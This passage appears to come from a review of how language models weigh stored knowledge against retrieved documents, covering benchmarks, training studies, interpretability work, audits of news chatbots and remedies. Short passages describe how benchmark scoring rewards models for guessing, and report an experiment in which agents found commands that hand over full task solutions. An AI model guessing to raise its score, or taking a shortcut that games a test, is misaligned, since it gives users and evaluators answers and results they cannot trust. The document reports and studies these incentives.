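Progress has been slower in a long board game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play an obscure wilderness game ten times and may take notes. They have the rulebook, so the difficulty is finding a good strategy. Early models scored about the same however often they played, and some kept repeating the same strategies. Later, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. The two-playthrough condition is a useful control for measuring the effect of practice, but like the no-memory condition in *Learn2Play Bench*, it does not isolate the effect of wrong expectations.

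### When prior knowledge speeds up or stops exploration

The same stored knowledge can help at first and get in the way later. In *PriorZero* (2026), a language model's suggestions guide a second program that learns to play text adventures by trial and error. When the language model stayed fixed, it was useful early on, especially in the large adventure *Zork*, which offers many possible actions. Later its advice no longer suited the second program, and scores levelled off. Results were poor even in a simpler detective game. The full system avoids this by continuing to train the language model during play.

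Familiar appearances can speed up learning in a similar way. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick out the most useful moments from a learner's past play. The researchers then changed the images given to this model, but not the game or the learner's own view. They either made the images misleading, such as by drawing a key as lava, or replaced every object with an abstract pattern. Learning was fastest with the original images, so both wrong and missing associations slowed it.

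In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), language models wrote programs describing how a small environment works. Replacing meaningful object names with uninformative labels lowered the rewards of one method, Pinductor. The other method, POMDP Coder, lost less and sometimes improved, perhaps because the original names were misleading. With only ten runs per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

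An agent can also find useful information and not act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of those cases. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, agents found documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and seldom change their plans when they find something else. Some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating, so a lack of curiosity may not fully explain the low rate.

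A program with no expectations can't make this kind of mistake. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that kept a map of the situations it had reached and the actions it had not yet tried. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the language-model agents of 2025, but such searches need many moves. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median human player who finished them.

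## Explanations from training and from inside the network

A model may fall back on stored knowledge or guess because of what its developers rewarded, the text it learned from, or how its network combines memory with the prompt. Researchers have studied all three, but seldom in the same models.

### Why guessing earns points

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is then always the best strategy. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average if it answers and none if it abstains. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they list give no credit for abstaining.

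Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when a search fails, and the best guess is often the stored answer. If a search for the head of Dunmore Tools returns only a catalogue and an address, answering "Quist" earns a point if she still has the job and loses none if she has left.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at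 two thirds.)

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives points per 100 questions on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point subtracted per error.

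| Model | No penalty, without safeguard | No penalty, with safeguard | Penalty of 1, without safeguard | Penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions, but a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject it.

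These results show which behaviour scores best, but not that pursuing high scores made the models guess. Incentives are also unlikely to be the only cause. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They overestimated their chances of being right even when the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

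Some of the tendency to produce false answers arises in the first stage of training, when a model learns to assign realistic probabilities to text and before anyone scores its answers. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can also classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether their probability exceeds a threshold. They prove that its rate of generated errors must be at least about twice its rate of classification errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, classification errors are unavoidable when the training text contains too little information.

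The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how much that text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theorem implies that the model will give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which is typical after the first stage of training but not after later stages. It applies to subjects such as a company mentioned in a single article.

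### When a document should outweigh memory

The scoring argument is about whether to answer at all. If a document and the model's memory give different answers, a reader can use Bayes' rule to work out which one to trust more.

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that Quist runs Dunmore Tools and a 10% probability that Denham does, then receives a page naming Denham. Suppose also that such a page is 20 times as likely to appear if Denham runs the company as if Quist does. The odds were 9 to 1 in favour of Quist, and the page changes them to 9 to 20. The probability of Denham is now 20/29, or 69%, so the model should switch its answer to Denham.

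If the model began 99% sure of Quist, the odds become 99 to 20 in favor of Quist. The probability of Denham is then 20/119, or 17%, so the model should keep its answer. With a document of this reliability, the two answers would be equally likely if the model had begun about 95% sure of Quist.

This example is idealised, since it allows only two candidates and a language model may not perform any such calculation. In *ClashEval*, models followed documents less often when they had given their first answer a high probability, as the example would predict. But most models in the *Three Regimes* experiment adopted almost every false sentence, even about famous subjects. That would be rational only if text in a prompt were far more reliable than the page in this example.

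The example also requires the probability that the answer is true today, rather than that it was true in the training text. A model might assign a 99% probability to Quist having run the company when its training ended. If there is a 20% chance that the company has since replaced her, the probability that she still runs it is about 79%. The same page then raises the probability of Denham to 84%, if he is the only alternative. For facts that change, a model that ignores the passage of time will give too much weight to its stored knowledge.

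### How training text affects the use of documents

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained models from scratch to find out which properties of the training text lead a model to balance stored knowledge with information in the prompt. Their main model, a small one with eight layers, learned the birth dates, birthplaces, universities and degree subjects of 50,000 invented people. They then tested whether it could recall these facts, whether it could use facts in the prompt about people it had never encountered, and whether its answers followed its memory or the prompt when the two conflicted.

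When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about a person, the model learned to do both. In the first paragraph, the model has to predict the person's birthplace from its weights, but in the second it can copy the birthplace from the first. Copying is a general skill, while recall requires learning each person's details, and the model learned to copy first.

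A model trained on these consistent documents followed a contradictory paragraph even when it had stored the fact with near certainty. Kim and colleagues then replaced 1% of the values in the first paragraphs with wrong ones. This was enough to make the model favour its memory once it had learned the facts well, because copying now sometimes gave a wrong value.

As the errors led the model to rely on recall, it lost much of its ability to use a supplied paragraph about someone who was not in its training text. Its attention shifted from the paragraph to the person's name, although it had stored no information about that person.

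The loss was much smaller when a few people appeared often in training and most appeared rarely, as in ordinary text. The model could not recall the rare people well, so it still benefited from information about them in its context. The table gives the model's final accuracy when the person was absent from training and the prompt contained the answer.

| Share of values made wrong | Everyone equally common in training | A few people common, most rare |
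|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With uneven frequencies and 1% errors, the model favoured memory for the most common people and the document for the rarest. Uneven frequencies without errors did not produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers who remove all repetition from training text, or balance its subjects too evenly, may weaken a model's ability to use both memory and documents.

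Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, developed in a similar order. Versions saved early in training relied more on the prompt, and later versions gradually shifted towards memory, with a stronger shift in larger models. Unlike the tiny model trained on data in which each person appeared equally often, Pythia-6.9B could use information in the prompt about new entities throughout training.

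### What later training changes

Developers usually follow the first stage of training with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this stage made two open models much less likely to give their stored answer in a conflict. The share of conflicts in which they did so fell from 87% to 18% for Pythia-6.9B and from 55% to 21% for OLMo-7B.

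Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the opposite result in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. During instruction tuning, reliance on the supplied text first rises and then falls. They found that the decline begins early in training, while scores on standard benchmarks keep improving, so a developer who watches only those scores would miss it.

The two findings can both be true, because Kim and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, and reliance on the prompt could fall from its peak but still end higher than it began. The choice of training examples probably matters too. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarizes why reliance declines: if a model can already answer many of the training questions without the accompanying text, training on them strengthens its stored answers instead of its use of the text.

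*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) compared models tuned on examples with accompanying text to models tuned on examples without it. Those tuned with the text relied more on supplied information, and stored and used less knowledge in their weights. This helps when the documents are good, but could leave the model with less to fall back on when a search fails.

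Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models became worse at extracting information from a user's text when the prompt used a chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the model's. Tests that omit this template may therefore miss a weakness that appears in chat products.

Later training affects how often models give stored answers, but the direction varies across model families. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after this training, using false statements about subjects such as capitals, authors and company headquarters. On average, the rate of stored answers fell by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. It fell by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3. We therefore cannot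 predict which source a model will favour just from knowing that it has had instruction tuning.

### How much retrieved text needs to be new

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how the benefit of retrieval changes as a model stores more. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models passages either from the same text or from text held back from training.

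They express the benefit of retrieval as a reduction in loss. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Apart from scaling constants, the reduction is *C* × *N*⁻ᵃ × (*D*/*N*)⁻ᵇ × log(1 + *kR*), where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *R* the amount of searchable text. The other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. On seven of nine benchmarks, *a* and *b* were positive, so retrieval helped less as models grew or were trained on more text per parameter.

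On multiple-choice questions, however, larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. Retrieved text can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable option, and this seems to have happened more often with small models. Whether retrieval mainly helps small or large models therefore depends on the measure.

For the larger models tested, searching text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching the text held back from training, so most of the improvement came from making old information easier to use.

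New information may add more than 8% to 28% to the value of retrieval, because the held-back documents came from the same web collection as the training text and could repeat facts the models had already seen. The benchmarks also ask mostly about science, common sense and general knowledge. For a question about an appointment made last week, old text would give almost no benefit.

### Tracing answers through the network

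Other researchers study what happens inside a trained model while it answers. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can change some of these numbers and see whether the answer changes.

In causal tracing, researchers first record a model's activations as it answers a question correctly. They then add random noise to the name of the question's subject, so that the model no longer answers correctly, and restore the recorded activations one point at a time. If restoring a point brings the answer back, the answer depended on information there. When the model is given no document, the most important point is usually the last token of the subject's name, where the network appears to retrieve stored facts.

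*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) applied this type of analysis to RAG and found that models relied heavily on the supplied text and made minimal use of stored knowledge. In one set of measurements on 1,209 facts, adding retrieved text reduced the influence of the name's last token tenfold in LLaMA-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, both small open models.

These measurements agree with the conflict experiments and, like them, cover only text that supplies an answer. The fact may still be in the weights even when the effect is small. If the document is enough to produce the answer, restoring the path from memory makes little difference, even if that path would have produced the answer alone.

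*ReDeEP* (2024), by Sun, Zang and colleagues, examined unsupported statements by RAG models. It measured how much attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, drew on the retrieved text. It also measured how much the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, changed the predicted words. When a statement was unsupported, the attention heads tended to use the text less, and some of the later feed-forward layers tended to change the predictions more. Together with the causal tracing results, this suggests that reliance on memory varies between answers and even within an answer. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3 versions with at most 13 billion parameters.

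### Neurons and attention heads

A small group of units called entropy neurons may affect how readily a model copies from its prompt. They change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words but have little effect on how those words are ranked. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Context Copying Modulation* using two-line prompts. For example, the first line states that Paris is the capital of Italy, and the second repeats the sentence without the country.

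To test whether these neurons affect the answer, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 of them in Phi-1.5 with their average values, and did the same with 100 random groups of 12 other neurons for comparison. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations changed the source of the answer more often than almost any random replacement did. In one case, the prompt falsely gave Kentucky's official language as Japanese. The model originally answered "English", but after the replacement it copied "Japanese" from the prompt.

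However, the effect was very small. Only 0.4% of answers that had come from memory switched to the prompt, compared with 0.2% for the random groups. The change was clearer among answers that had matched neither source, where 2.5% switched to the prompt, compared with 0.3% for the random groups. The neurons seem to reduce copying slightly, but they don't determine whether the model uses memory or documents. The evidence was less distinctive in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B than in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2.

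Earlier research found that some attention heads promote the stored answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changes slightly. The effects of altering several heads also did not simply add up. A head identified with one short prompt may therefore behave differently when the prompt contains a page of retrieved text, so weakening the heads that promote stored answers may not reliably make a model follow its documents.

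Fouilhé and colleagues also examined at which layer a preference between the stored and supplied answers becomes visible. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final word-prediction step to the activations of earlier layers. On prompts that named the wrong capital for a country, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Earlier layers may already contain the relevant information in a form that this method can't detect. The test covered all 31 of their models, but only with short prompts about capitals.

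### Signals that a name is familiar

A model could avoid many guesses about new entities if its network detected unfamiliar names and used that information. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested Pythia models on real subjects and on invented names of a similar kind. They searched the models' public training text for a sample of names from both groups and found that the real names typically appeared hundreds of times or more, and the invented ones at most twice.

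They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the name is real or invented. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signal came from layers just before the middle of the network.

The models nevertheless favoured specific answers about names they had never encountered. When asked for the birthplace of an unfamiliar cyclist, a model could safely answer "a town in his home country", but it would usually name a specific place. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the network has the information it needs to be cautious but doesn't use it.

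That conclusion is limited because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and it may partly respond to differences between real names and machine-written ones. Pythia models have also had no later training in declining questions. They learned to continue text, and ordinary text about a person's birthplace usually names a place.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, provides causal evidence from models that can decline to answer. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they found some features that responded to familiar names and others that responded to unfamiliar ones. Changing these features could make a model refuse a question about a familiar subject or invent details about an unfamiliar one. The questions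 were simple and covered players, films, cities and songs.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers built an approximation of the network that was easier to interpret, traced how its features affected one another, and changed the corresponding activity in the original model. Features that make the model decline a question were active by default, and features associated with familiar names suppressed them. The model therefore answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

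The same circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. According to Anthropic, recognizing Karpathy's name suppressed the model's tendency to decline, even though it could not recall one of his papers. The analysis covers only a few short prompts without documents, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether retrieved text changes it.

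If newer models work in a similar way, questions about an unknown company should be easier for them to decline than questions about a recent event at a famous one. Questions about a fact that has changed would be even harder to decline, because the model would recognize Dunmore Tools and recall Quist as its head, and a signal based on familiarity would not show that she had left.

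## Audits and case reports from deployed systems

A chatbot combines a model with a search engine, hidden instructions and rules about when to search. Most experiments isolate one of these parts. Auditors test the finished product by asking it questions, so they also catch errors caused by the parts interacting. But they usually see only the answer and its listed sources, which is seldom enough to tell whether a mistake came from the model's weights.

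### News assistants in 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind with 22 broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?"

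Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of opinion from fact. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing (31%) or accuracy (20%). The accuracy figure includes misquotations; without them, 464 answers (17%) had a significant factual error.

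The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common problems, but the journalists did not grade it separately, so 17% is only a rough upper limit. In the published examples, three assistants named Francis as the current pope in late May, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections instead of those held a month earlier.

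These are facts that have changed, such as when Paul Denham replaced Marta Quist at Dunmore Tools. In the conflict experiments, models usually corrected such errors when a document plainly gave the new answer. The audit shows that finished products still made these errors, at least in 2025, but it does not show how often the new answer had reached the model.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test, which should have improved the search results. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have steered assistants towards old pages on the broadcaster's site when newer ones existed elsewhere.

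The BBC had run a similar audit in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's results with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared since. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. Those figures come from products that ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

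### Four possible causes of an outdated answer

An outdated answer can occur because the product never searches and the model answers from memory, or because the model relies on memory despite a good search result, uses an old page, or misreads a current one. The auditors saved the text of each answer and the URLs of its sources. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that sorts the errors into types, adds details about some of the sources. The table gives the most likely cause in six cases, as far as this evidence allows.

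| Answer | Visible evidence | Likeliest cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Francis is the current pope | A cited source contained the right answer | Outdated memory | The search tool supplied an older copy of the page |
| Copilot: Francis is the current pope and died on 21 April 2025 | A link to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis | Outdated memory alongside a current page | A misreading of the page |
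| Gemini: Francis is the current pope | No source, only advice to look at a broadcaster's website | No search, so outdated memory | A search that found nothing useful |
| Copilot: NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | A 2023 news story, accurately reported | Outdated page | Outdated memory that agreed with the page |
| Copilot: a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | A BBC page from 2006 | Outdated page | Very little, since a model is unlikely to have stored this as current |
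| Perplexity: Putin has been president for 25 years (he was prime minister for four of them) | A source stating in summary that Putin has ruled for 25 years | Misreading | A stored generalization |

Copilot's answer about the pope is the most informative. It gave both the stored answer and the date of death. Unless its model had trained on text from after April 2025, the date must have come from a search, so Copilot repeated the stored answer even though it had retrieved enough to correct it.

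Other cases give no basis for deciding whether the error came from retrieval or stored knowledge. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that two NASA astronauts were expected back on Earth in February 2025. This was once a reasonable forecast, and Copilot could just as easily have retrieved it from an old article as learned it from training text of the same age.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. The EBU and BBC also cite a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as they adopted web search. This is consistent with Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstain less when they have documents, although developers changed much else that year.

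### Questions about the same day's news

In a later audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with search on 14 consecutive days in February 2026 and classified each error by its apparent cause. Every day, a language model wrote five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to the 2,100 questions.

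Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, then Grok 4 with 95.0%, GPT-5 with 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini with 69.0%. These scores overstate how well the chatbots would answer an ordinary user, who does not supply a list of options. On one later day, the researchers asked the questions with and without options, and average accuracy fell from about 87% to 70% without them.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by majority vote. The last column of the table indicates whether stored knowledge could have produced each kind of error.

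| Apparent cause | Errors | Share | Possible role of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficient | 581 | 38.8% | Possible, since the chatbot had to choose an answer without good evidence |
| The chatbot used a relevant source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | Usually small, since the answer followed a page |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% | Likely in some cases, but the category also includes faulty reasoning |
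| The chatbot misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% | Possible, if an expectation caused the misreading |
| The answer was outdated or confused the timeframe | 27 | 1.8% | Possible, but an old page could have the same effect |
| Other, mainly badly formatted answers | 227 | 15.2% | Mostly none |

Clear cases of a chatbot overriding its evidence therefore made up only about 1% of all answers. Fallback in the strict sense could be more common, because it would be counted in the first row, which shows that the search failed but not whether the chatbot then recalled something, guessed or followed a poor page. The smaller categories are also uncertain, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

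The second row shows a cause that the four explanations above leave out, which is the use of sources in another language that give a different answer. A BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. A chatbot that used the English sources reported their figures accurately but chose the wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues found many cases in which English sources replaced Hindi ones, and accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. An auditor who saw only the wrong number might easily blame the model's memory.

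Outdated answers made up only 1.8% of these errors, although the broadcasters had found them common. Newer models may explain part of the difference, as may the choice of questions. Suzgun and colleagues put the current date in each prompt and mostly asked for details of recent reports, so the models had no old answer to repeat. The broadcasters gave no date and asked about popes, ministers and alliances. A low rate of outdated answers on breaking news is therefore weak evidence about how models handle facts that have changed.

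### Assistants that denied an event or the date

A spacecraft fault kept NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on the International Space Station for just over nine months instead of the planned eight days. RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and got the answer that this was a misconception, perhaps inspired by science fiction films. The Finnish broadcaster Yle got a similar answer from Gemini.

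The answer to RTP listed no sources, so Gemini may not have searched. But the astronauts' stay began in mid-2024, early enough that it could have been in the model's training data. Gemini also partly misread a question about the past as one about the present, answering that no astronauts were stranded at that moment, which was true by June 2025.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a case with a clearer cause, which TechCrunch reported in November 2025. When he tried Gemini 3 before its release, its replies kept denying that the year was 2025, even after he showed it news from that year, which they called fake. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model checked the date and corrected its answer.

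Here the person reporting the error controlled the setting that caused it, which outside auditors rarely do. The case also differs from the conflict experiments, in which models usually adopted whatever a document stated. The model may have treated news from an apparently future year as implausible, and models in *ClashEval* tended to reject implausible values. A single conversation cannot show how often this happens.

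Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect of search on a larger scale by turning it off. Accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%, still above the 20% expected from random choice among five options. All the models' training had ended before the events, so some of the remaining correct answers were probably informed guesses. Others may have been recall, because a few questions concerned older background, such as when a district of Ankara had become separate from its neighbour.

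A chatbot can also be too willing to accept what a user says. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% scored 19% to 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Training a model to challenge unfamiliar claims would help with these questions but could lead to more denials like Gemini's, because without a search, a true report of a recent event may be as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one.

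### Legal research and voting rules

Professional tools search curated collections, which removes many unreliable pages but not outdated ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse.

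Asked which standard US courts apply to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The test was law for thirty years, so a model has probably stored it firmly. A legal database also contains many older judgments that applied it correctly at the time. The answer could have come from either source. A better model might fix an error that comes from stored knowledge, but an error that comes from retrieved judgments calls for a search tool that marks overruled cases.

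Voting rules change often too. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report for the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni sent 400 election prompts to each of six default consumer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Leading chatbots often gave outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers, according to the institute's summary, *NBC, NYT, POLITICO and more feature ISD's report on AI chatbot responses* (2026).

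The institute tailored prompts to ten US states, which it chose partly because they had recently changed their rules or faced lawsuits that might change them. Choosing such states is a good way to find outdated answers, but it probably makes them look more common than they are nationwide.

Error rates from different audits are also hard to compare. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. It found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Neither figure can be compared with a multiple-choice score or with the broadcasters' 45%.

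### Records that would identify the cause

Suppose a chatbot with web search tells a customer that Marta Quist runs Dunmore Tools. To find out why, an investigator would first need to know whether the chatbot searched. If it didn't, the answer came from the model's weights, either as a stored fact or as a guess. If it did, the investigator would need the queries, the pages returned and their dates, and the exact text passed to the model, because a page can be listed as a source even if the model received only two sentences of it.

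If every passage in that text named Quist, an outdated page is enough to explain the error. If one named Denham, the model either misread it or kept its stored answer. Testing the same model version without passages, and then with altered ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

Developers can record all of this, but outsiders usually receive only part of it. Even the list of sources may be hard to use. Suzgun and colleagues, for example, received redirect links from Gemini that hid the original addresses from their software. Products also change between an error and its investigation, so a later test may involve a different model or search index. An investigator would need the model version and hidden instructions used for the original answer, including any date those instructions gave.

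## Trials of remedies and of ways to measure reliability

To prevent wrong answers, researchers have tested checks that withhold doubtful ones, changes to how a model chooses its words, and new kinds of training. Many of these remedies make a model rely more on its retrieved documents or more on its stored knowledge, so they tend to fix one kind of error and cause another.

### Withholding doubtful answers

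Joren and colleagues argue against having a system abstain whenever its documents don't contain enough information to answer the question, because this would discard the many correct answers that models give in such cases. They instead combined a rating of the documents with the model's confidence in its answer.

Joren and colleagues used FLAMe, a cheaper model than the one they had used to sort their questions, to rate whether the retrieved text was sufficient. FLAMe read the text in pieces of up to 1,600 tokens, and they counted the whole text as sufficient if any one piece was. This method could miss sufficient text when a multi-step question needed facts from different pieces. To measure an open model's confidence, they drew 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether an answer was right. So many calls to commercial models would have cost too much, so they asked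 those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then used the rating and the confidence to predict whether an answer was wrong. The system withholds an answer when the predicted risk of error exceeds a set limit. An operator can make this limit stricter for medical questions than for others.

Adding the rating raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. If that means five percentage points, a user who asks 100 questions gets three or four more correct answers among the 70 given. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, there was no gain, and the regression gave the rating no weight.

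This check would not catch every outdated answer. An old page that names Marta Quist as head of Dunmore Tools would count as sufficient, and if the model's stored knowledge also gave her name with high confidence, the system would give the outdated answer.

Joren and colleagues also tried training models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The trained models often gave more correct answers but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

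### Giving the document more weight

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, a process called decoding. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) changed this process to give documents more influence, without retraining the model. In their main example, a document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", which was correct before 2022.

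Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. It draws the next token *y* from

softmax[(1 + α) × logit(*y* | *c*, *x*) − α × logit(*y* | *x*)],

where *x* is the question and any answer text so far, *c* is the document, and a logit is the model's raw score for a token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the formula raises the probability with the document to the power 1 + α, divides it by the probability without the document to the power α, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

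The next table applies the formula to invented probabilities, with α = 1 and only two possible answers.

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 80% |

For "Two", the calculation is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, and for "Three" it is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. Dividing each by their sum gives 20% for "Two" and 80% for "Three". The document had made "Three" more likely, but still less likely than "Two" until the adjustment. With α = 0.5, "Three" would reach only 62%.

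Longpre and colleagues altered passages by replacing the correct name with another. On these passages, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that followed the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original passages, LLaMA-30B improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the larger of two FLAN-T5 models fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same question set. Later work tries to avoid such losses. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which proposes a newer method of this type, cites a "no-worse" version of context-aware decoding by Tao and Agrawal.

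The method requires running the model twice for every answer and needs its probabilities for all tokens, which many commercial services do not provide. It also cannot distinguish a true document from a false one. If the document in the example had wrongly credited Argentina with a third title, the calculation would have been the same.

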